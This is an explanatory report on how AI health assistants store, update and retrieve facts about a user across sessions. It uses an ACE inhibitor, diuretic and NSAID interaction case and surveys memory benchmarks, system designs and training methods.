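# Training AI for tasks where safety depends on remembering earlier sessions

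## Why some tasks cannot be done safely one session at a time

Many AI assistants built on large language models now carry information about a user from one conversation to the next. That makes them candidates for work usually done by a family doctor, tutor or financial adviser, where the same person comes back for months and the right answer in June depends on something that happened in March. However, methods for training and testing language models were developed mostly for single conversations.

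A session is one continuous conversation between a user and an assistant. A longitudinal task runs over many sessions, and the right action in a later session depends on earlier ones. Managing a chronic disease is the clearest example, because advice that is harmless for one patient can injure another with a different medical history.

### A question about a sore knee

For example, a patient with type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure already takes metformin, a common diabetes drug. In session 1, the patient mentions starting lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor that lowers blood pressure. By session 4, the doctor has added a diuretic, which makes the body shed salt and water. In session 9, the patient asks whether ibuprofen is all right for knee pain.

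Nothing up to that point is unusual. The 2014 US label for a brand of lisinopril, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, allows a doctor to add a low dose of a diuretic when lisinopril alone does not control blood pressure. The same label lists a higher risk of kidney impairment when lisinopril is taken with NSAIDs, the class of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. According to the longer label text on DrugCentral, an online drug database, taking an NSAID with an ACE inhibitor such as lisinopril can lead to acute kidney failure, usually reversible, in people on diuretics.

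Doctors call the combination of an ACE inhibitor, a diuretic and an NSAID the "triple whammy". *Avoiding the triple whammy in primary care*, a guide for prescribers from New Zealand's bpac nz, explains how the three drugs reduce the kidneys' filtering. Blood enters each filter in the kidney through one small vessel and leaves through another, and the pressure in between drives the filtering. An ACE inhibitor lowers that pressure by widening the exit vessel, and an NSAID lowers it by narrowing the entry vessel. A diuretic can lower it too, by leaving less fluid in the circulation.

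The size of the added danger is less certain than its direction. I.M. Matters (2013), a newsletter for internists, summarised a study of 487,372 people in British primary care who took blood-pressure drugs. Acute kidney injury put 2,215 of them in hospital or on dialysis, about 7 cases per 10,000 person-years. Adding an NSAID to the other two drugs was associated with a 31% higher rate, and Medsafe (2013), New Zealand's medicines regulator, gives an 82% higher rate for the first 30 days. If the overall rate held for these patients, a 31% increase would mean about two extra cases per 10,000 people a year. But bpac nz cites a study of over 78,000 patients that found one case of harm for every 158 people who took all three drugs for a year, or about 63 per 10,000. The British study used a strict definition of kidney injury and excluded people with chronic kidney disease, which probably accounts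 for some of that thirtyfold gap. Nobody has firmly established whether a day or two of ibuprofen adds any risk.

A good answer in session 9 would therefore tell the patient, without alarm, that ibuprofen is a poor fit with these two drugs, suggest paracetamol first, and send the patient to a doctor or pharmacist if that is not enough. An answer is bad if it does not take the other two drugs into account.

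Suppose the patient takes the ibuprofen anyway, and in session 12 reports a blood test with an eGFR of 28. The eGFR, or estimated glomerular filtration rate, measures how well the kidneys filter, and lower is worse. This result makes a different drug, metformin, a problem. Under the labelling that the FDA requires, doctors should not use metformin below an eGFR of 30, and should not start it between 30 and 45. For someone already on it whose eGFR drops below 45, The Medical Letter, a drug bulletin, advises weighing the benefits and risks of continuing. The metformin dose on file has not changed since session 1 and was fine when the assistant stored it, but the new kidney result makes it unsafe.

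Human clinicians have trouble with this too. According to bpac nz, prescribers who add an NSAID to the other two drugs most often give joint pain as the reason. Of 115,980 New Zealanders on long-term treatment with a diuretic plus an ACE inhibitor or a closely related drug in 2017, 23% also filled a prescription for an NSAID that year, not counting over-the-counter purchases. Drug-interaction software in doctors' offices generally checks drugs two at a time, so a prescriber has to infer the three-way danger from a two-way warning. One of the guide's remedies is to add a note to the patient's record when the first two drugs are started, which serves as a simple memory for any clinician who later considers the third.

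### How widely people use such assistants

Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company, runs a health app called Ant Afu (AQ in its English press material). *MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test of medical memory built partly by Ant researchers, describes the app as serving tens of millions of active users with chronic disease management, follow-ups and medication guidance. Ant Group (2026) announced in February that the app had passed 100 million total users. *阿福App国际版已在非洲地区上线*, a Chinese business-news item from 钛媒体, reports that by early December the app had reached 150 million cumulative users in China and was answering about 20 million health questions a day. These totals include people who opened the app only once, so the number who rely on it for months must be smaller.

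The product is clearly moving towards following patients over time, though. In a November speech covered in 凤凰网's *阿福用户已达1.5亿！蚂蚁CEO韩歆毅：AI更大价值是让人少生病、少生大病* (2026), Ant's chief executive, Han Xinyi, gave the example of diet and exercise plans for older patients with chronic disease, based on changes in their blood pressure and blood sugar.

More than 300 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Since July 2026, US users have been able to connect their medical records and Apple Health data, and with permission ChatGPT can use them in any conversation. OpenAI first tried a separate health area, but more than 70% of early testers' health conversations happened outside it. The knee-pain question, too, may well come up in the middle of a chat about hiking. *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants*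 (Athni, 2026) reviewed five such products, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet's Verily. Several track a user's health over time, and Verily's includes a clinician-supervised programme for diabetes and hypertension.

### History, state and what an assistant can know

The history at session $t$, written $h_t$, is everything said, advised and measured so far:

$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

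Here $o_t$ is what the assistant observes in session $t$, such as a message or a lab result, and $a_t$ is its response, usually advice. The assistant never directly sees the patient's real condition, $x_t$, which includes how well the kidneys filter and which tablets the patient actually takes each morning. This condition changes over time, partly because of the advice, and the next condition follows a probability distribution $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t)$. Mathematicians call this a partially observed Markov decision process. A policy, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, is the rule that maps a history to an action, or to probabilities over several possible actions.

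Histories grow without limit, so in practice something shorter has to stand in for them. Textbooks usually reserve the word "state" for the hidden condition $x_t$. For an assistant, the state is the thing it can actually hold: a summary of the history, $s_t = f(h_t)$, with what it needs to choose the next action. Write $S(h)$ for the set of safe actions after history $h$. The state is sufficient if it supports the same safe choices as the full history. In symbols, for any two histories $h$ and $h'$,

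$$f(h) = f(h') \;\Rightarrow\; S(h) = S(h')$$

and the same must stay true after any later events. The last clause does a lot of work. If the patient asks about sleep in session 2, lisinopril may have no bearing on the answer, yet a summary that drops lisinopril at that point has already ruined session 9.

There is a classical sufficient state. It is the belief $b_t(x) = P(x_t = x \mid h_t)$, the probability of each possible condition given everything seen so far. When a new observation arrives, Bayes' rule gives the next belief from the old one:

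$$b_{t+1}(x') \propto P(o_{t+1} \mid x', a_t) \sum_x P(x' \mid x, a_t)\, b_t(x)$$

The sum predicts where the condition has moved since last time, and the factor in front weights each prediction by how well it fits the new observation. Nobody can write down these probabilities for a whole person, so assistants store notes and past messages instead (the next section covers the designs). The formula is still a useful standard because it discards the transcript, keeps only what bears on the present and the future, and revises old conclusions when new evidence comes in.

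Now let $f$ keep only the current session, and suppose two patients send the same message about knee pain. One takes lisinopril and a diuretic, and the other takes nothing. The safe action differs between them, but $f$ gives both the same state, so any policy that acts on this state must treat them alike. It will be wrong about at least one of them or needlessly restrictive with the other. A more capable model does not help, because its input doesn't include what each patient takes.

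The assistant cannot always give everyone the advice that suits the most fragile patient. Doing so is tolerable for ibuprofen, though annoying for people with healthy kidneys. But telling every diabetic to stop taking metformin would itself cause harm.

Asking questions is a more serious alternative to memory. An assistant could request a full list of medicines whenever someone mentions a painkiller, and OpenAI describes asking for missing context as one of the skills it trains for. This is a good habit, but it depends on what the patient knows and thinks to mention. An ACE inhibitor and a diuretic can come in a single tablet, so a patient may not realize they take both, and bpac nz reminds prescribers to teach patients that Nurofen and ibuprofen are the same medicine. In *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026), Jordan Dale, chief health AI officer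 at Houston Methodist Hospital, says that AI answers go wrong when patients omit context. Questions are also a poor way to recover trends. Wang and colleagues give the example of fasting blood glucose that rises from 7.2 to 9.8 mmol/L in a couple of days, a rise the assistant would miss if the patient reported only today's figure.

### Retaining a fact, noticing that it changed, applying it unprompted

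If the assistant keeps a record, then in session 9 that record must still include the lisinopril the patient mentioned eight sessions earlier and the diuretic they mentioned five sessions earlier. This is retention, the part people usually have in mind when they talk about an assistant's memory.

Facts can also change between sessions. If the doctor had stopped the diuretic in session 7, an assistant with a perfect transcript would have two statements about it, one of them now false. The older statement would be a superseded fact, meaning a stored fact that a later event has replaced. OpenAI warns its users that a connected record may still list a medication after the patient has stopped taking it. The metformin case is harder because no message contradicts the stored dose, so the assistant has to work out that a kidney result matters for a diabetes drug.

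The assistant then has to bring up the fact in its answer without being asked. The patient asked only about a knee, and a patient who knew to ask about kidneys would hardly have needed the help. An assistant that recommends ibuprofen has failed the task, even if it passes a memory test by correctly listing all the patient's drugs on request.

MedMemoryBench offers some evidence that a system can be good at one of these abilities and worse at another. Wang and colleagues simulated a year of care for 20 patients with chronic diseases, about 100 sessions each, and planted "trap" facts such as allergies and contraindications near the start. They then questioned various memory systems as the sessions accumulated. One approach, which works directly from the long conversation record, got 51% of questions about specific facts right, 77% of questions about the patient's latest state, and 44% of questions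 that called for open-ended advice consistent with the patient's constraints. The question types differ in format and scoring, so the gaps are only indicative. Still, the 77% alone would have been a misleading measure of how safe the advice was.

Acting unprompted can also mean acting when the user has asked nothing, for instance when the session 12 blood result arrives in a connected record overnight. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, reviewed 49 studies of medical AI agents published between October 2023 and June 2025, and found that about 92% of them showed no activation by events of this kind. Ant Afu, however, now uses its memory of a user to send reminders, for example about eating too little protein this week, according to 紫牛新闻's *蚂蚁阿福最新用户数达1.5亿* (2026). Sending a protein reminder is much simpler than spotting that metformin has become dangerous,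 but it is the same kind of action.

### How small error rates add up

Say an assistant has a 1% chance in each session of leaving out something dangerous, and that sessions are independent of each other. The chance of getting through $n$ sessions without such an omission is $0.99^n$, so the chance of at least one in 100 sessions is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

or about 63%. The odds pass one half at session 69. To keep the risk over 100 sessions down to 1%, the rate per session would have to be about 1 in 10,000. A test of single sessions would need tens of thousands of trials to confirm a rate like that, which is one reason why a good score on separate conversations says little about a year of care.

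The 1% failure rate is an illustration, not a measurement. Failure rates on benchmarks are far higher, but benchmark designers deliberately choose hard questions, and many real sessions don't depend on earlier ones.

Independence is the weaker assumption, because errors tend to cluster by patient. If the assistant handles 90% of patients perfectly but has a 10% omission rate with the rest, perhaps because they take an unusual mix of drugs, the average is still 1% per session. Over 100 sessions per patient, though, only about 10% of patients experience an omission, instead of the 63% expected if errors were independent, and those patients experience about ten each. An average over all patients would not reveal this higher-risk group.

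Errors also persist, which greatly increases the number of sessions they affect. Suppose the 1% is the chance that a session damages the record, say by losing the diuretic, and that nothing ever repairs it. The chance of at least one such loss in 100 sessions is still 63%, but each loss now carries over into every later session. Adding up $1 - 0.99^t$ for $t$ from 1 to 100 gives about 37, so on average 37 of the 100 sessions run on a faulty record, compared with one faulty session if errors were independent. Most of those 37 will pass without harm because the lost fact does not come up. A monthly check of the record against the pharmacy's list would remove much of this exposure, even if the assistant kept losing facts at the same rate, but it would not help if errors were independent.

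### The same structure outside medicine

Vatsal and colleagues also list finance and education among the fields where language models are used. Almost the same problem as in the knee-pain question can arise in financial advice. In session 3, a US client tells an assistant about selling an index fund at a loss to reduce a tax bill. In session 5, two weeks later, the client asks for a good cheap index fund, and the assistant recommends the same one. The recommendation looks sound on its own, but US tax rules disallow the loss if the seller buys a substantially identical investment within 30 days, so a client who follows it loses the deduction.

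Tutoring fits this pattern less closely. OpenAI offers students a version of ChatGPT called Study Mode, which Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) describes as a competitor to Google's Gemini for Education. A tutor can reasonably give a stuck student a generous hint, but doing so in forty sessions in a row may leave the student unable to start a problem alone. The danger comes from the assistant's own past behaviour, so the history $h_t$ has to include its actions as well as its observations. Advice can also shift gradually from cautious to lax with no new fact to justify it, a problem called drift that this report covers later.

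### How training works, in brief

A language model first learns to predict text, then becomes an assistant through further training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good responses and adjust the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make those responses more probable. If all the examples are single conversations, the model learns to imitate people answering someone they have never spoken to before.

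Reinforcement learning needs no model answer. The model produces its own attempts, and something scores each of them: a human, a program or another model. The score is the reward, and training raises the probability of actions that lead to high reward. In a longitudinal task the quantity to maximise is the expected total over all sessions,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in session $t$ and $T$ is the number of sessions. If a kidney injury shows up in session 12, somebody then has to work out which earlier action deserves the blame, a problem known as credit assignment.

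Much recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same task, and each attempt $i$ gets a score relative to the others, its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, and limits how far the model can move in one step. Suppose the model answers the knee-pain question eight times. Three answers mention the kidney risk and get a reward of 1, and five do not and get 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so the three good answers have an advantage of about +1.3 and the others about −0.8. If all eight had missed the risk, every reward would equal the mean, every advantage would be zero and the model would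 learn nothing from them. This is a problem when the safe behaviour is rare before training.

All of this depends on the scorer knowing the history. A grader who sees only session 9 cannot tell the two patients apart any more than the assistant with no memory can, and will give full marks to a clear, friendly, well-organised answer that recommends ibuprofen.

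## How an assistant stores and updates what it learns about a user

The lisinopril from session 1 can affect the ibuprofen answer in session 9 only if something carries that information between conversations. Talking to a language model doesn't ordinarily change its weights, so the information has to be kept outside the model as text or data. The memory system stores it, updates it, and retrieves it when a new message comes in.

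Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, a benchmark that scores these operations separately, write the process as a chain of functions:

$$\hat{M} = U(E(D)), \qquad \hat{y} = A(R(\hat{M}, q), q)$$

$E$ extracts facts from the dialogue $D$, and $U$ updates the store with them, producing the memory $\hat{M}$. Then $R$ retrieves what looks relevant to the question $q$, and the model $A$ writes the answer $\hat{y}$. If $E$ misses a fact, no later step can recover it. Chen and colleagues built simulated conversations of more than a thousand turns per user and marked about 15,000 facts in them. They found that existing memory systems tend to make and accumulate errors during extraction and updating, then carry them into their answers. A test that checks only final answers cannot show where these errors arose.

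### One fact, four steps

Suppose the patient said in session 1, "I'm taking lisinopril for now, to see if it brings my pressure down." At the writing step, a model reads the conversation and writes a note such as "User takes lisinopril." The note is true, but it omits that the patient was only trying the drug.

Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*. They gave models pairs of statements that differ only in verb form, such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida", and asked for a memory note on each. In 210 of 381 pairs, the models changed "am working" to a plain "works" in the note but left the other statement alone. The reverse never happened. Three released memory systems, mem0, Graphiti and Letta, lost the same cue, and with one writer model, mem0 also dropped the words "for now" from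 91 of 128 notes. None of the statements was about medicines, so the rate for lisinopril could differ.

The lost cue sometimes affects the model that later reads the note. GLM-5.2 acted without checking with the user on 64% of the "works" notes, but only 40% of the "is working" notes. Another model showed a smaller gap, others showed none, and one acted without checking more often on the "is working" notes. Panthi and colleagues recommend keeping the user's own wording as evidence. That looks more dependable than telling the model that writes the note to preserve the tense, which solved the problem for two models and made it worse for two others.

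How a stored note can safely be used later depends on its labels. A date on a note about a drug shows when the patient mentioned it, but not whether they still take it. If the note doesn't record its source, nobody can tell whether it came from a doctor's prescription, the patient's recollection or a guess by the assistant. In *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents*, a paper from Verily, Pugh, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticize standard retrieval systems for putting all of these in one searchable space and treating them as equally authoritative.

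The system has to update its notes in session 4, when the doctor adds the diuretic. It can add a second note, or it can merge the two into "User takes blood pressure tablets", which is tidier but loses both drug names. If the doctor stops the diuretic in session 7, overwriting the note erases the record that the patient ever took it, while leaving the note unchanged keeps a superseded fact in memory.

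Repeated rewriting can compound errors because each new version is based on the last. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested agents that store lessons from past tasks. Agents that rewrote their lessons in place scored 43.2, agents that could add and delete entries but not edit them scored 64.0, and agents that kept the raw records scored 76.6. The size of the gap may not carry over to facts about a patient. A reference answer in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a test of memory for scientific papers, gives a similar reason for keeping the original text: a system that extracts and updates facts can store a false one permanently, whereas a system that keeps the original text extracts facts only when it reads, so its mistakes don't build up.

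The knee-pain question is hardest at the retrieval step. The patient's message has no words in common with "lisinopril". Most systems search by shared words or by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Either method is likely to bring up old notes about knees. *MedCache* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of search on hospital records divided by medical specialty. The searches found only about 70% of the specialties that held the necessary evidence. A small classifier, trained to predict which specialty a question depends on, found all of them.

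### What each design makes easy and what it loses

The simplest design puts the whole history in the context window, the text that a model can take in at once. This design has no writing step, so the patient's remark about lisinopril is still there word for word in session 9. But the model has to read more text with every session. The version that Chan and colleagues tested read about 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each question, and some of the histories in HaluMem exceed a million tokens. The model also has to find one line from months ago and work out whether a later line replaced it.

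At the other extreme, an assistant can keep only a short list of saved notes, as ChatGPT's first memory feature did when it launched in April 2024. A user can read and correct the whole list in a minute, and it always fits in the context window. However, OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's account of how the feature has changed, acknowledges that it relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember a trip. Patients rarely give such a cue when they mention a new tablet, so the feature could miss it.

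A system that uses searchable extracts cuts the history into passages or single facts and fetches the few that best match the new message, so the store can grow while each question still takes little compute. Chen and colleagues consider plain-text retrieval relatively safe from memory errors, because people can inspect and edit the text. However, because the system retrieves extracts separately, a search may return the lisinopril without the diuretic, or an old dose without the new one.

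A graph stores items such as the patient, lisinopril and ibuprofen as points, and the relations between them as links. A search could start at ibuprofen, follow links to its drug class and then to the kidneys, and reach lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor. Zep, a memory product built on Graphiti, also tracks when a fact held and when the system recorded it. But a model usually has to build these links from conversation, and one missing link breaks the path. Chen and colleagues add that graphs take a lot of resources to maintain and that updates can leave them inconsistent, for example with the diuretic listed as stopped in one place and current in another.

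MemGPT, now Letta, is modeled on operating systems, which keep a little data in fast memory and the rest on disk. A small core of facts stays in the context window at every turn, and the model fetches anything else from an archive. The core suits drug lists and allergies because the model can see them when it answers the knee question, without having to search. Choosing what belongs in the core is difficult. In a simplified MemGPT that Chan and colleagues built, the core holds the most recent facts and one summary of everything older, so after enough sessions the lisinopril stays in the core only if it is included in the summary.

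A structured clinical record uses coded entries instead of sentences. One sample record from Pugh and colleagues lists a 10 mg lisinopril tablet as active, with the prescription date and a number from a standard drug vocabulary. A program can check that number against a table of drug interactions without using a language model. But the record will probably not include ibuprofen bought at a supermarket.

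Products can mix these designs. For the patient with the sore knee, a sensible mix would keep current drugs, allergies and kidney results in a core that is always in the assistant's context, and keep the original conversations searchable.

### How ChatGPT rewrites its memory in the background

Saved notes go out of date, so OpenAI moved most of the work of writing them out of the conversation. In April 2025 it added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that draws on many past chats to write an up-to-date account of the user. At first this only supplemented the saved notes. Dreaming V3, a version that can work without them, began reaching users around the start of June 2026. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, it writes a prose profile sorted by topics such as work and travel, instead of a list of bullet points.

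The process also revises facts as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip, without any input from the user. The old system could list restaurants in Singapore for a user who was already back home in California and asked for takeaway.

OpenAI evaluates memory against three goals: carrying useful context forward, following the user's preferences and constraints, and staying current over time. 爱范儿's *ChatGPT这个“做梦”功能，我希望所有AI都来抄* (2026) reported the scores below, which come from OpenAI's internal tests.

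| Goal | 2024: saved notes | 2025: saved notes and first dreaming | 2026: Dreaming V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying context forward | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

OpenAI's system improved most at keeping memories current, from almost no success, but it still fails a quarter of the test prompts for this. OpenAI's examples involve cameras, travel and vegetarian meals. A trip is an easy case because it has an end date that the system can check against the calendar, but it can't use the calendar to find out that a doctor has stopped a diuretic. OpenAI also doesn't explain how much each new profile builds on the previous one, which matters if repeated rewriting damages memories.

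Users can read and edit a summary of the profile and look up some of the sources behind a personalised answer, as Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes. According to 爱范儿, asking ChatGPT not to mention something only makes it less likely to come up, and removing it completely requires deleting it from every possible source, including old chats, uploaded files and connected apps. A patient who corrects an old dose in the summary may therefore leave the old dose in other sources.

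OpenAI still offers the older list of saved notes to paying users on the web. It ranks these notes partly by how recent they are and how often the user talks about the topic, so a note about a blood pressure tablet that the user mentioned once, months ago, would score low on both measures.

### Keeping the patient's account apart from the clinical record

Many general-purpose memory systems resolve contradictions by accepting the user's latest statement. This works for a new address, but Pugh and colleagues argue that it is unsafe in medicine. In their view, an assistant should look into a patient's report of stopping a drug, because silently overwriting the earlier record would hide the disagreement with the prescription.

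Their design has two stores. One, the narrative stream, holds short dated notes of what the patient has said. The other is a read-only extract from the patient's health record. After each message, a model proposes changes to the notes: insert, update or delete. A separate call to a model, the reconciliation engine, then compares each changed note $m$ with the clinical record $M_C$:

$$f_{\text{rec}}(m, M_C) = (d, E_c, s, \sigma, \psi)$$

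The output $d$ is 1 if there is a discrepancy and 0 if not, and $E_c$ lists the record entries involved. The significance $s$ is low, medium or high, $\sigma$ flags an immediate safety risk, and $\psi$ is a written justification. The engine also labels each note as an agreement, a contradiction, a gap (the patient reports something important that the record lacks) or clinically irrelevant. It never edits the record or speaks to the patient.

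In one test conversation, a patient said "I stopped taking that lisinopril a few days ago" and blamed the drug for dizziness. The note kept the drug and the reason for stopping. The engine found an active lisinopril prescription in the record and reported a high-severity contradiction.

To build the test, Pugh and colleagues started with 432 sessions of real text messages between 26 patients and human health coaches. They matched each patient to a computer-generated medical record and had a model write 243 more sessions, each with a planned discrepancy, for 675 in all. The engine caught 205 of the 243 discrepancies (84.4%) when it received correct notes, and about 172 (70.8%) when it received notes the system had extracted.

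Pugh and colleagues call the difference of 13.6 percentage points the error cascade. The scenarios, the records and the engine were the same in both runs, so the difference measures how much poor note-writing weakens the safety check that depends on it. It is the net effect of losing 39 detections, ten of which involved a safety risk, and gaining six because the system's own notes happened to be worded differently. The cascade does not cover anything the assistant does after a warning. It also excludes retrieval, because the engine sees the whole clinical summary each time.

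In one of the losses, a patient whose record listed a peanut allergy was looking at peanut butter bars and said, "I'm not allergic to anything major." The stored note mentioned only a snack, like a protein bar, to help with energy on walks, so the engine classified it as a routine preference. The note was accurate but incomplete, which is typical of the system. Its notes scored 4.8 out of 5 for faithfulness but fully captured only 26% of the facts they should have held. About another 45% were partly captured, often because the system is designed to keep the latest state of something and drop its history. Extraction also got worse in longer conversations, although the engine's detection rate did not.

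Using a stronger model does not necessarily solve the problem. Most of the results come from GPT-4o. When Pugh and colleagues repeated the test with the newer GPT-5.4, the notes were more faithful and less repetitive, but detection fell to 73.3% with correct notes and 56.4% with the model's own notes, because the model had a higher threshold for reporting a discrepancy. OpenAI has since released better models, and these figures are a poor guide to their performance.

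On the 432 real sessions, the engine reported no contradictions but labelled 16.6% of 1,124 results as gaps, which is about 187, or nearly one for every two sessions. A manual review found that the gaps reflected real clinical content, such as changes of medication. A clinic with thousands of patients would still need some way of sorting them.

### Recording when a clinical fact is valid

A clinical record can also mislead when nothing in it contradicts the patient, because hospitals repeat the same measurements. Chan and colleagues asked memory systems for one patient's most recent result on a blood-clotting test. The right answer was 38.6 seconds, but three systems, including one with the full record in its context window, answered 102.8 seconds, an earlier result from the same hospital stay. Using outdated evidence was the most common type of error for seven of the eight systems they analysed.

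Their own system, MedCache, turns each entry in the record into a fact with a concept, a value, a unit, a type of evidence and an identifier for the source. It also stores the time of the event, the time the information became available, and the interval during which the fact is valid. A blood sample from Monday may not have a result until Wednesday, and an assistant answering on Tuesday should not have it. In simplified form, the facts that count at time $t$ are

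$$V(t) = \{\, a : \text{available}(a) \le t,\ \text{start}(a) \le t < \text{end}(a) \,\}$$

MedCache also keeps a limited series of older values for measurements where the trend matters, so a new result doesn't erase the record of the decline that led to it.

In the running example, the diuretic's interval would end when the doctor stops it in session 7, and the eGFR of 28 in session 12 would replace the earlier kidney result. The metformin dose would still count as valid, so the system would need a rule connecting it to the kidney result to catch the danger. MedCache supports such rules. When a guideline sets a numerical threshold, the system recalculates the decision from the patient's values and flags any disagreement with the model's answer.

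MedCache then sorts the valid facts by medical specialty, and a fact can belong to more than one. Potassium, for instance, falls under both kidney and heart medicine. The trained classifier chooses which specialties' facts to retrieve for a question, and several specialist agents confer only when a decision has to reconcile advice from different fields.

Chan and colleagues tested MedCache on LEMMA-Bench, a set of 188 multiple-choice questions they wrote about 91 real hospital patients whose anonymised records span 5.8 years on average. MedCache answered 93.6% correctly, and the best existing system, ClinicalAgents, answered 91.5%. The lead of about four questions is well within the margin of error, and a repeat run of MedCache scored 92.0%. The reduction in text is more convincing, with MedCache reading 8,700 tokens per question against 31,500.

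The best evidence for tracking validity is that removing it lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 84.0% in the repeat run, and from 93.5% to 71.7% on questions that combine information from different times. In another test, Chan and colleagues added 20 outdated lab values and 100 irrelevant facts to each record. MedCache stayed at 70.8%, while a model reading the full record dropped from 41.7% to 33.3%.

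MedCache did much worse on written medical notes. On LongHealth, a benchmark of long clinical documents, it scored 44.0%, while a model that read all of the patient's documents scored 82.5%. Validity intervals suit lab values and prescriptions, which come with dates and codes. They are harder to set when a patient mentions trying lisinopril "for now", because the remark gives no end date.

### When the patient, the record and an old note disagree

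Suppose the patient mentions in session 9 that they stopped taking the diuretic two weeks ago, but the assistant's note from session 4 lists it and the clinical record shows it as active. It would be a mistake for the assistant to always believe the newest statement or always believe the record.

The patient usually knows best which tablets they take, but the medical record is more reliable on what the doctor prescribed and what the lab measured. The assistant's old note deserves the least trust because it only paraphrases something the patient once said, and the original words should override it if the system kept them. Age also matters more for some facts than others. Pugh and colleagues instruct their engine to give less weight to a two-year-old medication list, but not to discount a documented allergy because of its age. A patient's casual remark about having no major allergies should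 not override a documented one either.

While the disagreement lasts, the assistant can look for advice that is safe under every plausible version. If $h$ is the history in which the patient still takes the diuretic and $h'$ the one in which they stopped, the assistant should choose from $S(h) \cap S(h')$, the actions that are safe in both. This is easy for the sore knee, because suggesting paracetamol first and a talk with the pharmacist is safe either way. It is harder if the patient has stopped the lisinopril and asks whether to start again. Saying yes is wrong if a doctor stopped it for good reason, but saying no may leave high blood pressure untreated. The assistant should then escalate by passing the case to a responsible human.

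Pugh and colleagues suggest sending safety-critical discrepancies to the care team, asking the patient about moderate ones, and logging minor ones for the next visit. They did not test this, and their engine is not accurate enough to do the sorting alone. Its severity rating exactly matched the intended one in only 28% of scenarios, and it tended to underrate complicated cases. A model, rather than clinicians, produced the intended ratings.

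Often the simplest next step is to ask the patient whether their doctor told them to stop taking the diuretic or they decided to stop on their own. If the doctor told them to, the record is probably out of date. If the patient decided alone, the record correctly shows a prescription that the patient no longer follows, and the doctor needs to know. Until someone confirms what happened, the assistant should keep both accounts with their dates and sources, and mark the diuretic as stopped according to the patient.

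## Finding the right fact as the record grows

Keeping both accounts of the diuretic, with dates and sources, protects the patient from a careless overwrite, but it also makes the record longer. After a year, the record can hold hundreds of notes about the same few drugs, symptoms and test results. Wang and colleagues noticed that real health assistants become less accurate as their memory stores fill with similar or irrelevant entries, a problem they call memory saturation.

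### Why one person's record is hard to search

In a library, a new book about bridges has no effect on a search for books about kidneys. In a patient's record, nearly every new note concerns the same person and the same illness, and often the same drug. Write $q$ for the patient's message and $m^*$ for the note the assistant needs. A typical system fetches the $k$ notes most similar to the message, so the needed note arrives only if

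$$1 + \#\{m : \text{sim}(m, q) > \text{sim}(m^*, q)\} \le k$$

or in words, if fewer than $k$ other notes match the message better. Suppose $k$ is 5 and each other note independently has a 2% chance of matching better. With 100 other notes, the needed one arrives about 95% of the time. With 300, it arrives about 28% of the time. If the chance were 0.1%, as it might be in a varied library, 300 other notes would do almost no damage.

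These percentages are made up, but an experiment supports the idea behind them. In *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) added eight memories of different kinds to each of 50 travel-planning cases in which a stored fact had changed. The system fetched three memories per question. The table shows how often it then acted on the current fact.

| Eight added memories | Keyword search | Embedding search |
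|---|---|---|
| None added | 84% | 84% |
| Unrelated to the question | 82% | 66% |
| Repeats of old history | 50% | 38% |
| Conflicting values for the same item | 34% | 40% |

When stored values conflicted, keyword search retrieved the right memory in only 34% of cases, though the model used that memory every time it was retrieved. The record of a patient whose lisinopril dose has changed several times contains similar conflicts.

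Similar entries do so much harm partly because they lack distinguishing labels. *MINTEval* (2026) tested memory on simple computer-generated stories and found that accuracy fell as the relevant fact lay further back. Adding dates to both the facts and the questions recovered much of the loss, even though the facts were just as far back. Dates help less in practice, because a patient asking about ibuprofen does not mention the date lisinopril came up.

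Fetching more memories doesn't reliably help either. When Wang and colleagues raised the number fetched, most systems improved, but one, LightMem, improved up to ten memories and did worse at twenty.

### Other people's health in the same record

Users also ask about their families. Microsoft's *Health Check*, a summary of how people use its Copilot assistant, reports that 1 in 7 conversations about symptoms and managing conditions is on behalf of someone else. Many concern a child's wellbeing, an ageing parent's medications or a partner's test results.

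Suppose the patient with the sore knee mentions in session 6 that their father's doctor has stopped the father's lisinopril. If the system writes only "Lisinopril stopped", the record now contains a false fact about the patient, and a system that always favors the latest statement will replace the true fact with it. Even if the father's note is correctly labelled, a search can return it instead of the patient's because the two are so similar.

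*Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) examines what reaches the model before it writes an answer. The main test used 1,200 unfinished messages about people and projects. When each stored fact had a label for its subject and property, and the system served only the latest value under each label, no prompt contained an outdated value. Without the labels, 70.3% of prompts did. But facts about the wrong person still got through. Of 223 messages with an ambiguous first name, 145 brought in a fact about somebody else with that name.

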